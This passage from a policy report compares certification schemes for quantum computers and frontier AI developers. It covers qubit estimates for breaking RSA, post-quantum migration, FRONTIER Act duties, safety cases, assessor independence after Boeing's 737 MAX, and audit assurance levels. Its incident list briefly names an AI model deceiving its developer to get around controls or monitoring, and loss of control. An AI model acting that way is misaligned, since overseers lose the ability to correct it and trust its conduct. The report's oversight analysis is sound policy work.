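| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Qubits that never suffer one of the two main types of error |

The estimated requirement fell from 20 million qubits to 1 million between 2019 and 2025, halving about every 17 months. The 2026 estimates are lower still, but partly because they make more optimistic assumptions about hardware. The estimate of 23,000, for example, is for *cat qubits*, which are superconducting circuits designed to make one type of error very rare, and it assumes that this error never happens. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes another 2026 estimate, of as few as 10,000 qubits made from movable atoms. A regulator shouldn't treat any of these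 as the number at which encryption fails, but a threshold of a million physical qubits would now be reckless, even though it might have seemed cautious in 2019.

Better software also shortens the calculation. Its length is commonly measured by the number of Toffoli gates, which are operations on three qubits. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 6.5 billion of them. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* reported designs that need fewer than a billion, found with the help of a large language model.

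Keeping such methods secret is difficult. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google's quantum computing division, withheld the details of their attack but published a mathematical proof that it exists. About three months later, in June 2026, an independent team published a construction that needs comparable computing resources. A certificate requirement could stop a company from building a machine, but mathematicians elsewhere could still reduce the size of machine an attacker needs.

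Speed also matters, but the export table leaves it out. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that a million fast qubits with an error rate of 0.1 percent would break RSA-2048 in eight hours. A million trapped-ion qubits would take almost three months, even with an error rate of 0.01 percent, because each step takes about a thousand times longer. The faster machine could break a couple of hundred keys in the time the slower one needs for one, but the export table treats them alike because both have far more than 2,000 qubits.

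### Using error-corrected performance instead

A law could instead cover machines according to how much error-corrected computation they can do. The natural measure is the number of logical qubits and the number of operations the machine can perform before an error becomes likely. This measure works for any kind of hardware and automatically accounts for better error correction. If a cat-qubit machine could run the same computations as a conventional machine 20 times its size, the law would treat both the same way.

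The threshold has to be far enough below the danger point to give warning. A public demonstration of breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key would come too late, because Gidney's 2025 estimates put that at 742 logical qubits, just over half the number for RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposes an easier code-breaking problem as an intermediate benchmark, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

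A more general threshold might be 100 logical qubits that can perform a million operations with a better than even chance of no error. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take up to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, so this threshold requires one-twelfth as many logical qubits and one-ninetieth as many operations. Their design uses roughly 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, and at that ratio the threshold would correspond to about 40,000 physical qubits. A more efficient machine could reach the threshold with far fewer physical qubits and would still be covered.

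Under a performance test, a company could avoid certification by never running the demonstration. The law should therefore cover machines according to what they are designed to do, and inspectors should be able to run the test themselves. Discovering late that a machine needed certification is less serious for quantum computers than for AI, because officials can still switch the machine off.

A sensible scheme would use both measures. Companies would register when they build a machine that meets the export thresholds, and apply for a certificate when they plan one that would pass the performance threshold. Registration would cost little and would let the regulator track how quickly the leading machines are approaching the performance threshold.

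### Access through the cloud

Someone who wants to break a code does not need to own a quantum computer, because companies sell time on their machines over the internet. The export entry covers shipments of machines and related technology, but it does not clearly cover a foreign customer who remotely runs a program on a machine in the United States.

The Commerce Department recently dealt with a similar problem for AI chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the covered items as advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not quantum computers.

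Cloud access partly helps a certification scheme, because a company that rents out access to its machines can check each customer and refuse suspicious jobs, much as a DNA provider screens orders. Breaking RSA-2048 on a machine with 100,000 qubits would occupy the whole machine for a month, which would be hard for the operator to miss, but an attack that takes minutes on a larger machine would be easier to hide among ordinary jobs. The certificate should therefore cover the machine's operator as well as its maker, and require operators to keep records of large error-corrected calculations.

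### Replacing the encryption

*Post-quantum cryptography* is a strong alternative to certifying the makers of quantum computers. It uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, and it runs on ordinary computers. Once a bank has switched to it, the bank has much less reason to care who owns a quantum computer. The switch also protects against a foreign government's secret quantum computer, which an American or European certificate would not affect.

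A quantum computer that can break current encryption may arrive before organisations have replaced that encryption. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST proposed discouraging RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowing it after 2035. Britain's cyber security agency advised organisations in 2025 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031 and everything else by 2035. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* cites a countdown that puts a code-breaking machine less than four years away, at about 2030. Such predictions are very uncertain, but if this one is right, some systems would be exposed for about five years even if everyone met the 2035 deadline.

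Switching cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If a hospital sends records in 2028 that must stay private for 20 years and switches in 2031, anyone who recorded the transmission could still read it once a capable machine existed. Switching also cannot protect some abandoned property. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are in vulnerable accounts that their owners no longer use and may have lost the keys to.

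Of the 2026 proposals, the suggestion for these coins is the closest to quantum licensing. Governments could regulate their recovery as "digital salvage", similar to recovering treasure from a shipwreck, so that the money would not simply go to criminals or hostile states. This would license one use of a quantum computer but leave building one unregulated.

The European Commission has also focused on encryption. Anews' *EU proposes new fund to support strategic technologies, strengthen tech sovereignty* (2026) reported that the Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. HeadTopics' *EU-Kommission will Quantenindustrie pushen und Krypto-Umstieg erzwingen* describes the act as a framework to support the industry rather than regulate it strictly. The proposal would fund research, monitor supply chains and help companies grow.

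The proposed EU law's firmest security duty would fall on public bodies that buy technology. According to InfoCom's *Κομισιόν* (2026), some public authorities would have to include post-quantum cryptography in certain digital purchases that begin at least six months after the law takes effect. The requirements would depend on how critical the system is, how sensitive its data are and what the change would cost. If no suitable product exists, the authority would have to write a transition plan. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

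Governments should spend on replacing encryption first, because new encryption protects against every quantum computer, including those governments don't know about. Certification is worth adding for the years when a machine that can break the old encryption might exist and many systems have not yet switched. It could require the few companies with such machines to guard them, check their customers and refuse to break other people's codes. A certificate for this purpose could expire once the switch is largely complete, unless quantum computers turn out to have other dangerous uses.

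## Setting the conditions a developer must meet

Once a law defines which companies need a certificate, it has to state what they must do to get and keep one. Recent American bills and blueprints for AI draw on much the same list of conditions: a written safety framework, risk assessments, protection of model weights, records, incident reports, monitoring after release, responsible officers and protection for whistleblowers. They largely omit financial cover for harm, which many countries require of drivers and nuclear plant operators.

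Laws that list the same conditions can still differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a company promises in its framework to hold back a model only if the model gives a novice complete instructions for making a biological weapon. Tests then show that its new model explains nine of the ten steps. The company may release the model if the law only requires it to follow its own framework, but if the law sets a minimum standard, a regulator can reject the framework for setting the threshold too high.

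### The FRONTIER Act's duties by size of developer

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would give larger developers more duties, but it would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part. The bill would prohibit developers from knowingly misleading readers on these subjects. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to explain why and send the government a full copy.

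Every frontier developer must also report a *critical safety incident* to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them.
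- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The lowest tier has a gap. A developer's report must include the risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. Developer A in the earlier example had too little revenue to count as large, so it could truthfully report that it had made no such assessment.

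A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that applies to all its frontier models. The framework must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which an ability becomes a catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover outside assessment, security for unpublished weights, responses to incidents, and how managers make sure that staff follow the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company has followed the framework. The company must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

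Under the bill, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. This is registration rather than a licence, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the bill includes no test of fitness. Congress could turn the registration into a certificate by adding conditions and a power to refuse.

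A very large developer must also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The assessor reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will address any recommended corrections, and the assessor has seven more days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

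The bill does not explicitly require developers to assess a model before training it, and it does not require insurance. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can report incidents confidentially, but the bill does not protect them from retaliation. It also does not directly require a named safety officer, though the yearly auditor must check whether the company has put senior staff in charge of the framework and given them enough authority.

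### Minimum standards and companies' own rules

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum federal requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. The requirements must address every subject on the bill's list, but the bill does not specify how demanding they should be. The Under Secretary could, for example, require every company to have a threshold for biological weapons without deciding where that threshold should be.

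The minimum may also be hard to enforce. Large developers can be fined for breaching the section that requires a framework, but that section does not mention the Under Secretary's regulations. A developer could argue that it cannot be fined for falling short of the regulations because its framework covers all the listed subjects. Adding a sentence requiring frameworks to comply with the regulations would solve this.

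Similarly, the bill would fine a very large developer for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to its report, but not for having safeguards that the assessor finds inadequate. If the assessor finds an imminent danger, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order. If the danger is serious but not imminent, the main pressure on the developer is having to publish the report, with redactions.

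The strictest minimum is in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A federal regulator would set binding standards for five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI systems that automate AI research
- large-scale manipulation, especially by foreign states
- autonomy, including loss of control

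For each risk, a developer's framework would have to explain how the company tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, which results require a response, and when the company will notify the government. The framework would also have to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment, and the company would name an officer responsible for the framework. If the regulator and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would stop until they settled the matter. ARI also wants quarterly reports on how much of the company's own research AI systems are doing, including the share of computation they use without supervision and the share of their work that a person checks.

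ARI separates the compliance check, which tests whether the company follows its framework, from the adequacy check, which tests whether the framework meets the federal standard. Other proposals tend to mix the two. ARI would never let a private assessor make the final decision on adequacy. In the example of the nine steps out of ten, the company would pass the compliance check and fail the adequacy check.

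ARI's standards could also never become less protective. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if science improved, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. This would stop companies from weakening their commitments when a rival gets ahead. But there is no agreed way to measure that margin yet, so a regulator that had adopted a useless test might struggle to prove that dropping it was safe.

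OpenAI's proposal relies more on developers' own judgement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, reviews each provision of OpenAI's June blueprint. Under the blueprint, developers would test for severe risks, apply safeguards and explain why they are managing the remaining risks appropriately. They would also publish frameworks and reports, hire an auditor every year, report incidents, protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and protect whistleblowers.

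Eventually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. She also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties on testing, whistleblowing and liability depend on that term.

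An unclear definition can delay a law for years. In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later, according to Khan, officials had still not decided which incidents count. The FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident are a better start. They also cover models a company uses only internally, whereas OpenAI's proposal covers incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under its own proposal.

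Anthropic's draft bill would impose similar duties. The law firm Baker Botts reports that developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The firm mentions no federal minimum for the safety plans. The government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, so a poor plan would not be sufficient grounds.

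OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow the rules they propose, and they have an interest in keeping control of the details. They also know more than the government about how to test their models, which is a good reason to consult them. The government can do that without letting them decide what counts as adequate.

### What an applicant would have to show

Each condition needs evidence that an inspector can examine, because a regulator cannot certify a developer on a promise alone. The table lists possible evidence for each of the three technologies and marks the conditions for AI that do not carry over to DNA synthesizers or quantum computers.

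| Condition | AI developer | DNA synthesizer maker | Quantum computer maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Thresholds for each risk, the response to each, and who may stop a release | Rules on which jobs the machine refuses, who reviews flagged jobs, and what happens if the screener is unavailable | Rules on customers, forbidden calculations and security |
| Assessment before building | Forecast of the model's abilities, based on planned computation and earlier models | Longest strand the hardware could make, and ways a user might bypass screening | Planned error-corrected performance, compared with estimates for breaking encryption |
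| Assessment before release | Test results, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts | Results when an inspector tries to make forbidden sequences | Measured performance. **Does not transfer:** tests for dangerous behaviour |
| Protection of weights or designs | List of people who can copy the weights, access logs, and results of a simulated theft | **Does not transfer:** weight security. Instead, proof that users cannot disable screening | **Does not transfer:** weight security. Instead, controls on designs and remote access |
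| Records | Training runs, tests and release decisions | Jobs, screening results and changes of owner | Customers and large error-corrected calculations |
| Incident reports | A practice report completed within 72 hours | Log of suspicious orders and bypassed checks, with the reports sent | Log of break-ins and attempts to break other people's codes |
| Monitoring after release | Samples of usage and action taken against abuse. **Does not transfer** to downloaded models | Regular contact with each machine in use | Job logs if the maker runs the machine; otherwise the operator's duty |
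| Responsible officer | Named person with written power to stop training or release | Named person with power to stop sales or suspend a machine | Named person with power to refuse a job |
| Whistleblower protection | Confidential channel, ban on retaliation, and records of how managers handled complaints | Same | Same |
| Financial cover | Insurance or reserved funds for a set amount of harm | A smaller amount, plus money to keep screening running if the maker fails | **Transfers poorly:** victims may never learn who broke their encryption |

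Conditions about people transfer most easily from one technology to another. Any company can name a responsible officer or set up a confidential channel for complaints. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts to write because existing American laws on corporate fraud and finance provide models. A law still has to specify which concerns it protects and whom an employee may tell.

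Developers cannot monitor copies of a model that people have downloaded, so the tests before its release should include attempts to remove its safeguards.

Financial cover matters because a company that goes bankrupt cannot compensate its victims. ARI and OpenAI would both keep developers liable for harm, but neither lists insurance among its requirements. One option is to require $1 billion of cover, the amount of damage at which the FRONTIER Act begins to treat a risk as catastrophic. If an insurer charged 1 percent a year, the policy would cost $10 million a year, about 3 percent of the bill's spending threshold for large developers. The same policy would cost a DNA synthesizer maker with $20 million in yearly sales half its revenue, so the required cover should depend on the technology and the harm it could plausibly cause.

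Insurance would also leave the worst cases uncovered. If a disaster killed 100,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $1 trillion, a thousand times the $1 billion of cover. Insurance would mainly be useful for compensating people for smaller disasters and giving insurers a reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

### When to write principles and when to write exact rules

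A condition can be a broad principle, such as "keep the model secure", or an exact rule, such as "require two employees to approve any copy of the weights". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for choosing between them. Exact rules are easier to enforce and make it clear what companies must do, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better and leave room for new safety methods, but enforcing them takes more skill and more case-by-case judgement.

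Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a requirement can be by considering how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and whether a company's interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. The choice depends mainly on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will change, and whether industry dominates the body.

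They applied the method to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. Reporting requirements can be quite exact, because governments know what information they want and companies may prefer to withhold it. Security requirements should be moderately exact, since national-security experts know a lot about protecting secrets, but some ways of attacking AI systems are new. Model tests and rules on when to add safeguards should stay broad for now.

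Most of this still seems right in late 2026. Lawmakers can set exact deadlines for incident reports and exact periods for keeping records, and they can require developers to name an officer. They are not ready to write an exact test for loss of control. Khan found in June 2026 that experts had not agreed on how to measure loss of control or how far AI systems can improve themselves. The methods were not settled even for cyberattacks and weapons.

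Rules for DNA synthesizers can be more exact, because many dangerous sequences are already known. A rule for quantum computers can specify exact numbers of error-corrected qubits and operations, but it can only require operators to take reasonable care in judging whether a customer is trying to break someone else's encryption.

AI companies want to release models quickly and do not bear all the costs of an accident, which is normally a reason for exact rules. Schuett and colleagues nonetheless favour principles at first, because a regulator with little expertise could write the wrong rules. They would make up for the looser wording with close supervision, possibly including officials based permanently in developers' offices. This approach depends on a capable supervisor, because broad principles alone would leave companies free to interpret them without oversight.

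### Testing the acceptable-risk standard

The hardest condition in the FRONTIER Act is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A very large developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Weighing benefits against risk is reasonable, since society accepts some risk from every useful technology, but the bill does not specify whose benefits count, how to compare money with lives, or how certain the conclusion must be.

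A developer applying for certification could submit a *safety case*, which Schuett and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe. For biological weapons, the developer might argue that the model gives a novice little help beyond what public sources offer. If the model can give dangerous help, the developer would have to show that filters block it, that staff catch users who get past the filters, and that thieves cannot copy the weights. The developer would then estimate the remaining risk and weigh it against the benefits.

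Suppose three assessors receive the same safety case. They agree that the worst plausible disaster would kill 100,000 people, and they each value a life at $10 million, so the total loss would be $1 trillion.

| Assessor | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | Pass |
| Second | $20 billion | 4% | $40 billion | Fail |
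| Third | $4 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | Fail |

The second assessor thinks the disaster is more likely. The third agrees with the first about the danger, but counts only benefits that people could not get from existing models. None of them has made an obvious mistake. With a benefit of $20 billion, the model passes if the probability of disaster is below 2 percent, but nobody can currently measure that probability precisely enough to tell 0.5 percent from 4 percent.

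The standard also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits were $200 billion a year, a model with a 19 percent yearly chance of killing 100,000 people would pass. And the standard would not require a developer to adopt a cheap safeguard once the model's benefits exceed its expected harm. In the first assessor's calculation, a $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected $2.5 billion in losses each year, but the model would pass without it.

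The standard would be much better if it also set a limit on the probability of catastrophe that no benefit could override, and required developers to adopt further safeguards whenever these cost clearly less than the harm they are likely to prevent. The probabilities would still be uncertain, but a developer could no longer use large expected profits to justify weak protection.

### What tests and safety cases can prove

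One success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed attempts prove much less. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help and all fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if people with bad intentions make 10,000 attempts a year, a rate just below that would still allow almost ten successes.

Even this result holds only if the testers are as good as real users at *elicitation*, or drawing out a model's hidden abilities. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described model testing as "currently more art than science". Developers are better at it than governments because they know their own models. Without a developer's help, an assessor may underestimate a model, but relying on that help means trusting the company being assessed.

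Safety cases have a related weakness when they combine several safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and staff miss 1 in 10. The developer may claim that only 1 in 1,000 gets past both, which is correct if the two fail independently. But if the wording that fools the filter also fools the staff, as many as 1 in 100 could get through, ten times the developer's figure. An assessor should test the safeguards together and ask what could make them fail at the same time.

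Two competent assessors would probably agree on whether a model had completed a dangerous task, whether a filter existed and whether a simulated attack had reached the model's weights. They would be less likely to agree on the yearly chance of catastrophe. Current evidence can therefore justify refusing a certificate to a model with a proven dangerous capability and poor safeguards, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough under the FRONTIER Act's definition.

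### Starting with procedures

The case for starting with procedures is that a regulator can check them now. An inspector can find out whether a company tested a model, kept the results, named an officer and reported an incident on time, without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Khan thinks published frameworks and reports are the part of OpenAI's blueprint that Congress could set up fastest, because companies and California's law already provide templates. The regulator could also learn from these documents which methods work, and write better standards later.

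American nuclear regulation shows the risk of writing detailed technical rules too early. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, but these did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and critics found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because the government at first knew more about nuclear technology than industry did. It knows less than industry about AI, which makes detailed rules even riskier.

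A company can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous. Suppose Developer C tests its new model on schedule, but the testers use weak prompts and miss the model's ability to attack power grids. The company has kept its records, its officer has signed the forms and the auditor has found no breach. Or suppose the testers find the ability, and a properly appointed committee reviews the results and releases the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to explain how it reviews results before deciding on release, but does not require it to withhold a dangerous model.

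This reply does not justify waiting for perfect tests, but it does show that procedures alone are too weak a basis for a certificate. A first version of the scheme could combine exact procedural rules with a few limits that do not require anyone to calculate the total risk:

- A developer may not start a training run that it expects to produce a dangerous ability until it can protect the weights from theft.
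- It may not release a model, or use it internally beyond testing, if tests have shown a dangerous ability and the required safeguards are not working.
- It may not publish the weights of such a model unless the safeguards still work after outsiders have tried to remove them.
- If the regulator disputes a safeguard, the developer pauses the affected work, as ARI proposes, until they resolve the dispute.

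The regulator would have to define what counts as a dangerous ability for each risk, starting with the few abilities that testers can measure best. For cyberattacks, it could set secret tasks on simulated networks and make the safeguards compulsory once a model completes a given number of them. For loss of control, where tests are less developed, it could begin by requiring developers to submit a safety case and let it question the people who wrote it. As testing improves, the regulator could replace more of these case-by-case judgements with fixed thresholds.

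## Choosing who assesses developers and keeping them independent

A rule requiring developers to protect their models' weights achieves little unless someone competent checks that they comply. A government could send its own inspectors, license private firms to do the checks, or authorise some of the developer's employees to do them on the government's behalf.

Government inspectors have no client to please, and they can read secret intelligence, such as reports of foreign attempts to steal a model. But AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them more. Agencies are also exposed to politics. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a body that only supervises assessors may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps.

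Private firms can pay better, and a firm that works for several developers learns which safety methods work across the industry. However, these firms usually depend on fees from the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues add that qualified evaluators are scarce and that many share professional circles and opinions about AI risk with developers' staff. A firm could therefore overlook the same dangers as its client even if it had no financial conflict of interest.

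A developer's own employees know the model best, already have access to it and cost little extra, but they work for managers who want to release it.

The best choice of assessor depends partly on the technology. A private laboratory could do most of the checking of DNA synthesizers, because any competent tester who enters a forbidden sequence into a machine should get the same result. Government staff would be well suited to inspecting quantum computers that are close to being able to break codes, because there would be few such machines and inspectors might need secret estimates of what breaking a code requires.

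### What went wrong at Boeing

The FAA lets some manufacturers appoint employees who check designs and sign documents on its behalf while staying on the company's payroll. Boeing had this authority when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS in each of two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

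During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, increasing the most it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extending it to work at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

A House committee's 2020 final report found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not told the agency about possible safety problems. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and Boeing did not share the result with the FAA. In a 2016 company survey of employees acting for the FAA, 39 percent of those who replied reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes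 overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, so using only government inspectors would not have removed the company's influence.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who will act for it, and supervisors who interfere with those employees face fines. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

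Separately, in 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the safety certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

An AI developer's staff could reasonably run routine tests that an inspector can repeat. They should not decide whether a new ability is dangerous or whether a late change needs a fresh assessment, because managers have the most reason to pressure them on those decisions. Developers also change their models far more often than Boeing changed the 737.

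### Independent verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private bodies called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only very large developers must hire an IVO, which must report at least every six months. Other large developers need only the yearly audit, and their auditor needs no licence. Kalkar and colleagues also list very large developers in their table, but in one passage they describe the duty to hire an IVO as applying to large developers.

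To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods.

An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to list many minor warnings in case one later proves important.

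The bill would require developers to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report any serious limits on what it could examine, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another assessor reaches the same findings.

The rules on money are weaker. The bill forbids a developer from tying its yearly auditor's fee to the results, and forbids either from having a financial interest in the other. IVOs have a more important job, but the bill leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it.

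IVOs would also face little legal liability. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because a single disaster could bankrupt any firm that took on the work. But protection this broad removes a reason to be careful. Congress could instead let victims sue for gross negligence, up to the limit of the IVO's insurance.

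Assessments might start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence. Even if that licence came on the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law. If no suitable firm applied for a licence, the duty to be assessed would never take effect.

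### What the states have enacted

Of the five state laws on AI assessors, only the one in Illinois requires a developer to undergo an assessment.

| Law | Must a developer have an assessment? | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Creates a voluntary state designation for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | No | Requires AI auditors to register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs |
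| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | Requires competent and financially independent auditors, but names no body to approve them |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Has a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful |

California's governor signed both laws on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state AI law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

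BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments to SB 813 on 24 August that dropped a proposed state standards commission and made clear that the bill does not require developers to be audited. BSA still considered a state framework for independent verification organizations premature.

California and Connecticut offer developers a legal advantage for being assessed instead of requiring it. If someone sues a California developer over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it. Connecticut lets verified companies use their assessment as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may attract careful companies, but a company that expects a bad report can avoid the assessment.

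Illinois requires developers to hire assessors, but nobody checks those assessors in advance. California will check assessors but does not require developers to use them. A developer in Illinois could choose a California-designated IVO for its yearly audit, which would give the public some assurance about both the developer and its assessor, but neither state requires this.

### How much an audit can establish

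"Independently audited" can mean anything from three weeks of queries to years of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences clear. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access | Conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
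| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to the insides of key systems, with samples of training logs, records of computer use and staff interviews | The assessor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
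| 4, very high | Permanent tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The first level was already possible in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected the second to become practical by mid-2026. They recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible with current technology, but thought both might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

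At the first two levels, the assessor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Boeing's conduct shows why a government should not rely on that assumption. Until the third level is practical, whistleblowers and surprise inspections have to provide some of the protection against deception.

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs enough access for the second level and possibly parts of the third, but does not specify how thorough an assessment must be. Cost is no reason to choose the lowest level, since two assessments a year at $1 million each would come to about 0.06 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that the bill's spending threshold implies for a very large developer. A shortage of qualified people is a much more serious obstacle. A certificate should state the assessment's level so that an insurer or a foreign government knows how far to rely on it.

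### Who pays and who selects

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities received top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues expect similar problems if AI developers choose and pay their assessors.

An IVO can have a strong incentive to be lenient even if it risks losing its licence. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the IVO an average of $5 million in revenue. If losing its licence would cost it $30 million, the IVO would still be better off financially being lenient unless doing so raised its chance of losing the licence by more than one in six.

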